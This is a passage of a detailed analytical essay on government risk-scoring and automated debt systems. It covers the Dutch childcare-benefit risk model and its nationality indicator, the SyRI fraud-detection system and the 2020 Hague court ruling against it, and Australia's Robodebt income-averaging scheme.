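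One of those orders led to an investigation of 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter on the results. In two further cases, officials used the scores as one criterion for testing a sample, then investigated 130 people. The number who lost benefits in the three quick-scan cases is unknown, because the final reports do not record it and another inquiry counted a different number of people.

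The scores also influenced joint inspections of addresses by several public bodies. The office put forward 107 addresses at least partly because of a risk score, and 56 of those solely because of it. Inspectors would investigate an address only if at least one other body had also selected it. Benefits changed at 11 of the 107 addresses. The researchers found no systematic sharing with SyRI.

These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of claims that went to caseworkers in the ordinary way. They are also incomplete, because in the early years staff handed out scores on request without recording it, and the researchers did not search individual employees' mailboxes. PwC wrote that the full extent of the sharing could not be established.

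It also found that only a small circle of employees understood what drove the scores. Most colleagues who asked for a score would therefore have received a number they could not interpret. In three assessments, analysts calculated risk scores for childcare providers. Separately, the office explored basing providers' scores partly on the scores of the parents who used them. A nursery with many low-income customers could then have been rated risky because of who its customers were, and its score could have led investigators to the same parents.

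### What the inquiries said about files and reasons

The National Ombudsman was the first to report, in August 2017. He examined how the office had treated 232 families whose childcare benefit it had stopped during an investigation of one childminding agency, and concluded that it had been disproportionately harsh. The office's correspondence with him also dealt with the model. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens report cites a written statement to the Ombudsman for its finding that caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score. The office had therefore described the practice to an outside watchdog before it became a public issue.

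A government advisory committee chaired by the former minister Piet Hein Donner then published an interim report in November 2019 and a final one in March 2020. It concluded that the office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them. It also introduced the phrase "institutional bias" to describe how officials had approached parents in the group investigations. The same committee asked to see who had the 1,000 highest risk scores.

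In late 2019, some parents who were trying to see their own files received copies in which officials had blacked out page after page. The redactions were the obstacle for these parents, since an explanation of the model would not have told them which document the office thought was missing.

The data protection authority's inquiry, published in July 2020, was the first of these to examine the model closely. The authority could not say what harm the use of nationality had done to anyone, and the Ministry of Finance admitted in its reply that it did not know how this had affected individual parents.

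In December 2020, after questioning ministers and officials in public, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). It found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law in its treatment of the parents, and it blamed ministers, parliament, the civil service and the administrative courts. It also strongly criticised how poorly ministers and parliament had been informed. The report focused on the all-or-nothing law and the group investigations, and the model was a minor part of it. The government resigned in January 2021.

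In November 2021, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed three fines totalling €2.75 million on the finance minister for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file until June 2020, using nationality as an indicator in the model, and using it in investigations of organised fraud. The minister did not dispute the facts.

The authority increased two of the fines because it judged the processing discriminatory. It also faulted the office for not cooperating enough, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament. When the authority followed up two tip-offs in 2017, it was falsely told that the office held no data on Dutch claimants' second nationality. The office did not correct this, or its denial about the selection of claims, until April 2019. In the meantime, it continued scoring claims by nationality for more than a year. If the authority had known,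 it might have intervened sooner.

European data protection law requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent. The authority based its fines on the first two requirements, and it imposed no fine over caseworkers not knowing why they were checking someone. It found that the office had discriminated by nationality. Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling, but the authority found no ethnic profiling because the office had not aimed to distinguish people by ethnicity or race.

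The last large inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, was a full parliamentary inquiry, the most powerful kind parliament can hold. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), appeared in February 2024. The committee placed part of the blame on the Tweede Kamer, the lower house that had set it up, for driving harsh fraud policy. It found that the media had both fuelled that policy and exposed its effects.

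*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* lists the committee's criticisms of the model: inadequate technology, a lack of statistically relevant indicators, no correction for bias, and the spread of unlawfully processed data and scores. The committee concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and had stigmatised people. It also objected that officials had confused the risk of an incorrect claim with the risk of a fraudulent one. Too few documents survived for anyone to reconstruct how the office developed the model.

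The criticism of the indicators is hard to reconcile with the office's account of how it chose them, unless many of the past judgements used to test them were wrong.

### How much of the harm came from the model

One view is that the model deserves much of the blame because it steered checks towards particular groups. Another is that the law and the group investigations caused the damage, and that the model was one of several ways a claim could reach a caseworker.

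The Benefits Office's 2024 study is the main evidence for the second view. For childcare, its comparison group was claims from HotHor, the list of people with unusually large benefits. For housing benefit, it used people a caseworker had earlier marked for manual review. The office conceded that the housing group was unsuitable because many of those people had just been checked, so only the childcare figures are useful.

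| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Reminder sent | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Telephone contact | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Objection or request for revision | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| Objection or request granted | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
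| Marked for deviating treatment | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Later recognised as a victim (excluding the group chosen for this) | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The office concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. Most of the figures support this, and the model's group received more reminders. The main exception is the mark for deviating treatment, although it rarely led to a new request for evidence. The comparison leaves out the most serious consequence, the "intent or gross negligence" label. The office had no figures for that label in the HotHor group, so it is impossible to tell from this study whether the rate of almost 12 percent in the model's group was unusually high.

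The study is also limited to comparing people who were checked with one another. By design, it does not assess whether the model was right to select them. If every check was harsh, being selected was itself the harm, and equal harshness does not show that the model was harmless. The state secretary had come close to saying this in December 2021, when she wrote that people with the highest scores had a greater chance of a large correction because the office applied the law too strictly.

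The comparison also cannot show whether giving caseworkers the reasons for the flags would have helped. A reason such as "This family receives a large benefit" explains why a family was selected, but it does not point to a particular error for the caseworker to look for.

About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected are recognised victims. That is about a fifth of the roughly 26,000 people in Bouwmeester's account of the scandal. (The 26,054 childcare claims that the model selected are a different group, and the similarity of the numbers is a coincidence.) The true share is probably lower, since some of the 5,500 will have been harmed by a different check and the government has recognised more victims since that estimate. But the 5,500 may also be an undercount, because it starts in 2014, leaves out the model's first months, and misses anyone who never applied for recognition.

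On this evidence, harsh law was the main reason a check could end so badly, and the group investigations brought in many parents whom the model had never selected. The model mainly affected who was checked. Without it, the office would probably have spent the same staff hours on other claims, perhaps from HotHor, and many of those parents would have faced the same demands and debts. The model would then be responsible less for the total harm than for who suffered it. That is still a serious charge, because nationality was one of the factors that determined who was harmed.

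### Compensation

The recovery operation that began in 2020 pays recognised parents at least €30,000. It covers parents whom the office treated wrongly, whether or not the model had selected them, but it does not compensate anyone for the selection itself. A foreign parent whose payment was delayed for months by a check that found nothing wrong may therefore have suffered discrimination without counting as a victim of the benefits scandal.

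The Ministerie van Financiën said in April 2022 that it was examining whether to compensate people for the use of the model. In June 2023 it was waiting for an analysis of what happened after selection. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* provided that analysis in December 2024. The office then wrote that the results would have to be weighed with all the earlier reports, and that it was watching similar schemes at the tax administration and the student finance agency. Five years after the model's last run, the question of compensation was still undecided. Individual claims would be difficult to settle in any case, because the office says it cannot reconstruct whether it was right to select a particular person.

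## SyRI, 2014 to 2020: a risk model that a court could not check

SyRI was broader than the Benefits Office's model, which scored claims for the office's own benefits. It let the Dutch social affairs minister combine files from several public bodies and search them for people who might be misusing benefits, evading taxes or breaking labour law. Civil rights organisations sued the state over SyRI in March 2018, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled largely in their favour. The judgment is the fullest public description of the system, but much of that description comes from the legislation and the government's own statements, because the government would not show the judges the risk model.

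Investigators were linking files to check welfare recipients before Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from January 2014. In 2005 a project called Waterproof used water consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators switched to linking files in an environment known as the "black box", which they used until 2010.

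### Who could ask for a project, and with which data

To use SyRI, two or more public bodies had to form an alliance and apply to the minister. Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service and supervisors such as the labour inspectorate could take part, as could UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, and SVB, which pays state pensions. The police and public prosecutors could not apply or supply data, but they could obtain risk reports on request.

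An application had to name the project's aim and duration, the data each body would supply, the indicators and the risk model. The official explanation of the rules warned that without these details, linking files could become a "fishing expedition". But by the time of the hearing, the inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which was designed for checking whole neighbourhoods.

A national steering group advised the minister on each application, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate belonged to the group, could join projects and analysed the results.

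The rules allowed 17 categories of data: work, fines and other sanctions, tax, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, business activities, housing, identity, civic integration duties, past compliance with the law, education funding, pensions, duties to prepare for work, debts, benefits, permits and health insurance. Some were narrow, such as health insurance, for which the bodies could supply only whether a person was insured. Others, such as tax and property, were broad. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify (paragraph 6.98).

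### From linked files to a risk report

The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, carried out the first phase. It merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept a separate key. Software then compared the coded records with the risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and anyone whose total exceeded a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. The bureau used the key to identify only the potential hits and sent their data to the labour inspectorate.

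The government told the court that an indicator's points depended partly on how rare it was, with rarer indicators earning more. If one household in a thousand rented several lock-up garages and one in ten had moved house recently, the garages would count for more. But rare things are often legal, so a family with an unusual but honest living arrangement could collect points too. The government answered that the inspectorate had verified from practice that its indicators could point to abuse, but it did not show the court how.

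The government also described the model as a "simple decision tree", which usually means a sequence of questions, each leading to the next. Its description of points and a cut-off sounds more like a scorecard. The two descriptions may be compatible, but nobody could tell without seeing the model.

In the second phase, analysts at the inspectorate checked the identified records for false hits and decided who was worth investigating. The minister then sent a risk report on each of these people to the bodies in the project and entered it in a register, where it could stay for two years. The recipients had to tell the minister the outcome of each report, and the inspectorate could adjust the model in response.

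### What a municipality's investigators received

The law required every risk report to include the finding of increased risk and the supporting data, but not the indicators that had applied, the points for each or the cut-off. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), the responsible agency also received the person's score.

Whether the data showed an investigator why someone was selected depends on the case. One of the government's examples was a person who received welfare as a single householder and healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. An investigator who saw those two facts would know what to check. But if a score came from six small oddities in tax, housing and vehicle records, the investigator would have the data without knowing which oddities had mattered or how close the person had been to the cut-off.

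In Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam, SyRI's analysis went through a further step before it reached investigators. Its 137 risk reports on people there led to a list of 41 "risk addresses" for the local project team. VNG Kenniscentrum Handhaving & Naleving's *Wijkgerichte Aanpak Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel* (2018), the project's final report, describes the delivery of the addresses but mentions no reasons attached to them. If the team received only the addresses, it would not have known what to look for there.

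Investigators also had to keep the data in a risk report confidential, so even an investigator who understood why SyRI had flagged someone might have hesitated to tell that person.

### Five projects and hardly any results

Between 2008 and 2014, joint teams from Dutch agencies ran 160 anti-fraud projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its precursors. From 2015, only five SyRI projects began under the new law: two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

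The Capelle project is the best documented. The team began its checks in April 2016 without SyRI, because the Inlichtingenbureau lacked the capacity to process data for Capelle and Eindhoven at the same time. Relying on what the agencies already knew and on what the final report calls "professional intuition", the team investigated 113 addresses and found no violation at 62 of them.

*High-Risk Citizens*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, counted 113 SyRI risk reports. When a member of parliament asked about that figure, the state secretary for social affairs replied that none of the 113 files had come from SyRI (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)*, 2018). She instead gave figures of 137 reports and 41 addresses, and said she could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure because the data had been destroyed, as the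 rules required.

A year later the same member asked what SyRI had added. The state secretary conceded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2019) that SyRI's reports had played no part in the investigations in Capelle. Some data fields had been filled in wrongly, so the links between the files did not work as intended. The project's final report seems to differ slightly, since it records that six of the SyRI files went to the municipality and six to an outreach team that offered care. Both accounts can be true if the project team passed these files on without investigating them.

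The ministry received the final report in March 2018, nine months before the state secretary's first answer, but did not publish it until June 2019. She blamed staff changes for part of the delay.

Rotterdam's mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped a SyRI project in 2019 because it "went too far", DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. Citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, it also reported that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any actual fraud in the other four areas.

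The deletion rules protected people's privacy, but they also made later checks harder by removing the records that would have shown whether SyRI had been right to flag someone. The state secretary rejected the suggestion that better records were needed, saying that the government kept the project proposals and announced each start date in the official gazette. Those documents show why a project began, but they don't explain why it produced a report on a particular person.

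### The argument over secrecy

SyRI's model looked for specific data and combinations of data. The government argued that if these were public, people could change their behaviour or their records to avoid a match, and SyRI would catch fewer offenders. The state secretary considered this more serious than the loss of openness. The ministry told AlgorithmWatch that if the model were public, lawbreakers would know exactly which stored data to concentrate on.

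The argument that fraudsters would adapt is stronger for some indicators than for others. A fraudster who knew that several lock-up garages counted against him could rent the next one in his brother's name. When the indicator is a contradiction between two claims, the obvious way to avoid a match is to make the claims agree. Some people would do that by telling the truth, as the government wants, but others would lie consistently and SyRI would miss them. In any case, the government had itself published a few indicators, including the garages, in the papers that accompanied the bill.

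Even if people could evade every indicator, the argument would justify withholding the model from the public but not from judges. In *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM*, a legal commentary on the judgment, Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020) suggest that the state might have used a rule of Dutch civil procedure to show the information to the court alone. The argument also does not justify refusing to tell someone whom investigators had already cleared that a report existed.

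The claimants objected that the risk models were secret and that people could learn of a risk report only by asking. Their case depends on a report having real consequences for the person named in it, who would then need a way to contest it. To do so, that person must know that the report exists and what it was based on. The law guaranteed neither, so people had no effective way to challenge a report.

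The state secretary had told parliament in 2018 that a risk report was not evidence of an offence and could lead only to further investigation. Any sanction would rest on what investigators found, and the person could appeal against it. The government therefore argued that people did not need to know why they had been selected, because they could contest the grounds for the decision. This is a serious argument, but an appeal helps only people who receive a sanction, not those whom investigators visit and clear or those who stay in the register without knowing it.

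### The court's answer

The court did not deny that people might adapt to a published model, but it treated secrecy as the government's "deliberate choice". That secrecy left the judges unable to assess the government's account of what SyRI was (paragraph 6.49). Neither the law nor the government in court explained how the inspectorate had validated the model or verified its indicators (6.89). It was therefore impossible to verify how the "simple decision tree" was made or what steps it contained, and the court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report (6.90).

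The same paragraph applies this point to people who were never flagged. They also had a right to follow what happened to their personal data, but they could not know whether the government had processed it on proper grounds.

The judges found that the law did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had used their data or produced a report on them (6.54). The minister had to announce each project in the official gazette, and municipalities could send residents a template letter. Otherwise people had to ask for access to the register, which they were unlikely to do unless they already suspected something. The court accepted that a report could not be the sole basis for a sanction, but held that it significantly affected a person's private life because it could be kept for two years and passed to the police or prosecutors (6.59).

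In paragraphs 6.91 to 6.95 of its judgment, the court saw a risk that SyRI, by using so much data and risk profiles, would make unintended connections based on bias, for example against people of lower social and economic status or with an immigrant background. The government pointed to the inspectorate's human check, but the court found this insufficient because the method of the final selection was also secret. The court concluded that nobody could establish whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. In the childcare benefits case, by contrast, the data protection authority had the model's scorecards and could see that it assigned points for nationality.

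The court objected that the law gave no insight into the model "or at least" lacked further legal safeguards to compensate (6.95). It also criticised the lack of independent review of a whole project before the data were linked (6.99). It did not say that the model had to be public, which suggests that a law that kept the model from the public but required an independent body to test it might have had a better chance of being upheld.

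### What the ruling left standing

The court declared that the section of the act governing SyRI and the chapter of the decree setting out its procedure had no binding effect. It found that they violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the interference was not shown to be necessary and proportionate. The decision ended the use of SyRI in practice but contains no order to stop using it, although the American Society of International Law reported that the court had issued one.

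The ruling left in place another section of the same act, which lets public bodies form alliances and exchange data to combat fraud without SyRI. The team in Capelle had used that section for its 113 files, so the ruling did not affect the legal basis for the part of the project that led to investigations. The ruling also did not apply to models that cities used on their own welfare recipients, such as Rotterdam's.

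The court agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud (6.5) and held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8 (6.102). Earlier Dutch judgments had accepted file matching with limited data and objective criteria, and the court distinguished SyRI from those cases without disapproving of them. It also rejected the claimants' argument that the law was unnecessary because SyRI's projects had produced nothing. It held that effectiveness did not have to be proved in advance and that the scale of fraud was reason enough to act (6.76 and 6.77).

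The case did not establish what kind of model SyRI used. The claimants suspected deep learning, a technique in which software finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. The court assumed that the government was not using it, but noted that the law would have allowed it (6.51 and 6.63). The court also did not decide whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under European data protection law (6.60). The model stayed secret, even though the claimants had won largely because of its secrecy. The court refused to order disclosure of the models used in Eindhoven and Capelle, on the ground that the claimants could pursue this in the administrative courts (6.115).

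People who had already lost a benefit after a risk report gained little directly. Bastiaans and colleagues thought it worth asking the agency to reconsider, but they saw an obstacle, because the evidence that investigators had gathered supported the decision and the report had only prompted them to look. The three lawyers were still uncomfortable treating everything that followed as lawful, since there would have been no investigation without the report.

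### Criticism of the judgment

Lawyers criticised the ruling both for being too cautious and for reaching too far. Bastiaans and colleagues, who found it too cautious, noted that the court promised to review the law fully but later said it had to show restraint. They argued that a national court does not have to give its own legislature as much leeway as the European Court of Human Rights gives states. They would have preferred a stricter review because SyRI deeply affected fundamental rights.

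They also complained that the judgment did not give public bodies a usable checklist. It required a system to be transparent, have a defined purpose and use no more data than it needs, but did not specify how much disclosure is enough. Amsterdam, for example, was preparing a model to predict housing fraud at individual addresses. The city said it had studied the ruling and was checking its algorithms for bias, but it could not tell from the judgment whether that would satisfy a court.

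In another commentary, *NJ 2020/386*, Dommering (2020) attacked the court's legal reasoning. The court had interpreted Article 8 of the European Convention using detailed principles of transparency and data minimisation that come from European Union law. Dommering called this circular. The Union's charter of rights must give at least as much protection as the convention but may give more, so the convention does not necessarily go as far as Union law. In his view, the judges should have said openly that SyRI also violated Union law.

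The Dutch government could have used this point on appeal to argue that the convention alone requires less transparency. But this argument would not necessarily have saved the SyRI legislation, since Dommering's own solution was to add EU law to the grounds for the ruling.

Bastiaans and colleagues also asked whether the court would have ruled differently if the government had shown the judges the model. They thought it might well not have, because the law itself has to contain the safeguards for such sensitive data. On that view, a private demonstration would have let the three judges check the model, but the next person flagged would still have been unable to check it.

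### No appeal, and a new law

The state secretary told parliament on 23 April 2020 that the government would not appeal, so no higher court examined the reasoning. Dommering doubted that the claimants had got the halt they wanted. The government was considering a version of SyRI with more safeguards. He thought cases like this one improved the quality of legislation, while politicians still set its direction.

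The government had recently introduced a bill on data processing by alliances of public bodies, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, when Bastiaans and colleagues published their commentary in July 2020. They wrote that it would give a legal basis to several arrangements similar to SyRI. Members of parliament repeatedly asked what the government had learned from the judgment and how it would prevent a court from striking down this law too. The bill has since become law.

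## Robodebt, 2015 to 2019: debts that Centrelink staff could not explain

SyRI's risk reports led at most to an investigation. Robodebt skipped the investigation and treated a mismatch in the records as a debt unless the recipient resolved it.

Australia's Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia, ran Robodebt through its benefits agency, Centrelink. The department began with pilots in 2015, moved the process online in 2016 and stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. Services Australia lists four official names for successive versions of the scheme. The Online Compliance Intervention was the version that caused a public outcry at the end of 2016.

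The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence and heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter, in which the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, explains how the scheme worked.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department had been comparing its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the tax year, while benefit recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. If the two totals differed, the recipient might have declared too little.

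Compliance officers used to investigate such differences by hand. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after that.

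Officers already used averaging, but only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the result matched their real income. The Canberra Times reported that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland until July 2017, described the older practice to the commission in much the same way.

In the older practice, a mismatch was only a reason to select a case for review, and the officer still had to find a ground for the decision. Under Robodebt, the department also treated the mismatch as the ground for the decision unless the recipient could disprove it.

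The government introduced Robodebt to save money. Its 2015 budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments in the three tax years from July 2010, or about 289,000 a year, which was more than fourteen times the number of files that officers had been reviewing annually. The forecast savings depended on involving staff as little as possible. Soon after the full online launch in September 2016, the department was sending 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

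The commission also thought the forecast was based on a mistake. A discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the old reviews had already dealt with the largest discrepancies, which probably accounted for most of the money.

### How a mismatch became a debt

In its first letter, the department told recipients to go online and respond to the tax office's figures. It sent the letter to the postal address or online government account it had on file. Many of the benefits dated back years, so some people had moved or no longer checked the account. The wording ("You need to tell us") implied a legal duty to answer, although the letters did not invoke any of the department's statutory powers to demand information.

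People who logged on saw the employer's name, the amount earned and the dates the employer had given. Some confirmed these details because they were correct for the year as a whole. The department did not warn them that it would then average the amount over those dates, even if they had worked for only part of that time, so an accurate answer could produce a debt.

To dispute the result, people had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. At least when the scheme began, the department told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from an earlier Senate inquiry, quotes one witness's objection that the process made clients "prove their innocence".

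If the recipient did not reply, confirmed the figures or could not explain the difference, the system used averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes averaging over the whole tax year. According to the royal commission, however, the system often used the employment dates that the employer had supplied. Both descriptions can be correct because employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

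Averaging was meant to be the fallback, but it became the usual method. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online process. This was foreseeable, since only about 40 percent of people had contacted the department during the 2015 pilots.

The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee". It then deducted money from current recipients' benefits and required others to agree to a repayment plan. If they did not respond, it could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds. Many people first heard of the debt from a collector.

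### An illustrative debt

Adding simplified benefit rules and illustrative figures to the earlier A$13,000 example shows how averaging produced a specific debt. A man earns A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses his job and truthfully declares no earnings while on a benefit for the other 13. He may earn A$150 a fortnight, known as the free area, without losing any benefit. Above that, a taper reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned.

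His employer gives the whole tax year as the period of employment.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | None | Full rate |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings under averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | Not applicable | A$0 |
| Reduction under averaging | Not applicable | A$175 |

He owes nothing, but the false overpayment for each benefit fortnight is (500 − 150) × 0.50 = A$175, or A$2,275 over 13 fortnights. A penalty of A$227.50 for failing to declare income he did not have brings the total to A$2,502.50.

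The result depends heavily on the dates the employer entered. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only the first half of the year, the system could have spread the A$13,000 over those 13 fortnights and calculated no debt.

A woman could have records identical to the man's, with A$13,000 on her tax file, a benefit in the second half of the year and no declared earnings. If she had earned A$500 every fortnight all year and concealed it from Centrelink while on the benefit, she really would have been overpaid A$2,275 under the same rules. No calculation based on those records alone could show which of them owed money. The employer's payroll records could show this, and an officer following the old procedure would have asked for them.

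Averaging gives the right answer for her because her pay was steady. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, wrote in The Conversation that steady pay was unlikely for the many recipients who did not work standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Someone who worked from July to December and then started a course could have the same earnings pattern as the man in the example. Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about the method in 2017, when he found it hard to believe that the department could be using it.

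### Letters with no reasons and no number to call

The debt notices did not explain this arithmetic, and the commission concluded that nobody could understand how the department had calculated the debts.

The employees who designed the process deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the first letters so that recipients would have to respond online. They had taken advice on "behavioural insights", which means using knowledge of how people behave to influence what they do. The department also told compliance officers to direct people to the website, so a recipient who did reach an officer might be sent back to the screen that had confused them.

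The department had not tested those screens with users before the launch. It planned to do so in 2017, after it had sent tens of thousands of letters.

According to Crikey (2017), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that letters sent before 20 January 2017 had no number to call for help with a debt notice and did not explain how to ask for more time or a reassessment. The department replied that its new letters contained much more information, including employment details from the tax office, and made clear they were not debt notices. It began sending them by registered mail. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, told senators that it was also using simpler language and allowing 28 days for a reply instead of 21, according to SBS's *Senate committee investigates Centrelink debt recovery*.

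These changes addressed some real faults. Registered mail made it less likely that people would first learn of the matter from a debt collector, and an extra week gave them more time to find payslips. But recipients of the clearer letter were still asked to disprove an average. The Digital Transformation Agency had four days instead of four weeks to review the online programme that January. It warned that its involvement should not count as an endorsement of any changes to what users saw, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

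Senators on the earlier inquiry noted that people tended to assume the department was right, according to the Parliament of Australia. Even when the explanation was poor, some people did not become suspicious, and they had little to check a debt against if they did not know how the department had calculated it. Some asked a charity for help paying, and the charity was the first to suggest checking whether they owed the money.

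### Staff who did not know the calculation

*Accountability and justice*, the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' May 2022 inquiry report, describes what happened when people asked Centrelink about their debts. The blog post *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces the relevant chapter. Witnesses and people who made written submissions said that the letters did not explain how or why a debt had arisen, and that staff could not help when people called to find out. Some callers were told that their information was not on file. Others received answers that contradicted what Centrelink had told them earlier, or found that its records did not match their own.

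Most of this evidence came from people with debts and their representatives, so it cannot show how often calls went badly. Testimony from staff supports it, however. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, quotes several anonymous submissions from current and former employees. One former employee, who had left Centrelink because of the scheme, recalled "barely any information" for frontline staff when it began.

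The commission found that compliance officers struggled with the online system too. This was partly because it contained errors besides averaging. It sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared, and it mishandled certain allowances. When it failed to match employers' names, it could count the same earnings twice. For example, if a bakery appeared under its trading name in one record and its company name in the other, one job might look like two. An officer who understood averaging but missed the duplicate would have explained that debt incorrectly.

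The department also had to bring in many workers on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms, because the online process had failed and so many recipients needed help. Many of these workers probably explained debts less well than permanent staff, although the commission did not say so. They had less time to learn the benefit rules, and they arrived when the system was most confusing.

The department denied that a lack of staff was the problem. Jason McNamara, a general manager there, told a Senate hearing that compliance had seen "very much the opposite" of cuts, The Canberra Times reported. Melissa Donnelly, the national secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, later wrote that the agency had been "gutted" over a decade and was filling gaps with insecure work. Both statements could be true, since the department may have added temporary staff to compliance while the wider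 agency lost experienced people. Donnelly had planned to publish her members' own words about Robodebt but decided they were too distressing.

In 2017, Nadine Flood of the same union told senators that staff were receiving more abuse from clients in financial stress, according to SBS.

Some advocates told the committee that freedom of information requests were often the only way to get the relevant records, which sometimes let them identify the likely source of a debt and test the figure. The royal commission, however, found it "virtually impossible" for recipients who wanted to appeal to tell from the department's documents what had happened. Advocates probably did better because they had seen more of these debts. An experienced welfare lawyer can recognise an average in a column of identical fortnightly amounts, which a recipient with one debt notice may miss.

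### Staff who knew it and had to carry on

Other employees understood the calculation well enough to object to it. In one of the submissions that Johnson quotes, a former Centrelink worker wrote that staff at their service centre thought from the first day that averaging was unlawful and unfair, because it did not reflect how customers worked. They raised this at meetings with their manager and team leaders. According to the submission, managers told them in strong terms not to raise it again, and threatened and intimidated them when they wanted to take it higher. A second submission describes a colleague in the compliance division who called the idea illegal at an early meeting and was not invited to later ones.

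Anonymous accounts like these need some caution. Their writers chose to come forward, nobody cross-examined them in public, and they wrote after the government had admitted that the debts had no proper basis. Hindsight may have led some of them to believe they had known all along that the debts were illegal. But frontline staff could see without a legal opinion that a person with no job in March had not earned A$500 a fortnight that month. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor, who gave evidence under her own name, also told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme about serious flaws she had seen in the work herself. The commission later recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff on new programmes and give them a better way to report problems.

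Training these employees in how averaging worked would have changed little. They could already have told a caller that the system had spread a year's pay across fortnights, including those when the caller was not working, but they did not have permission to treat this as an error and correct it.

Staff sometimes could not even stop a debt from being collected. The Senate committee heard about a woman with a brain injury whose debt a tribunal was reviewing. Centrelink had noted on her file that recovery should pause, but the debt recovery team kept calling her. When her representative complained, staff first suggested that the calls were a scam, then later admitted that a computer was making them and that they could not override it. They could only offer to reduce the amount she had to repay. Campbell had promised senators in 2017 that collection would pause during reviews, so the department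 was failing to follow its own policy.

Another witness worked irregular shifts in youth care and never knew in advance how much she would earn. She said Centrelink told her to guess her earnings each fortnight and then sent her a large debt. She produced some payslips, but they made no difference.

Staff could still cancel a debt in some circumstances. One former employee wrote that they had seen the department cancel a debt of A$10,000 in about 55 minutes, while a client who had said she would take her own life stayed on the line. If that account is accurate, somebody in the department had the authority to cancel a debt within an hour, and a client in crisis could get a debt cancelled when someone with payslips might not.

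The pressure also affected staff's judgement. One worker said they were so exhausted by talking to people in debt every day that they stopped questioning decisions they knew were wrong. When employees stop reporting mistakes, an agency that relies on them to do so loses a safeguard.

### A calculation that could not justify a debt

If the man in the example called, a well-trained officer with time and permission to speak freely could explain the calculation to him. He might follow every step and still say that he was out of work for the 13 fortnights he was on benefit. The debt would stand unless he could prove that.

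The officer's explanation is accurate but gives no lawful ground for the decision. The Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person earned each fortnight, because the benefit was meant to support people when they had little or no income. An average could establish fortnightly earnings only alongside other evidence that the person's pay was steady. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt.

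In the department's defence, it had asked recipients for better information and used the average only when they had not supplied any that it accepted. McNamara told senators that clients needed to provide the right data, and that in most cases the agency had found their original income reports incorrect. An agency has to act when people ignore its letters, and some of those people had been overpaid.

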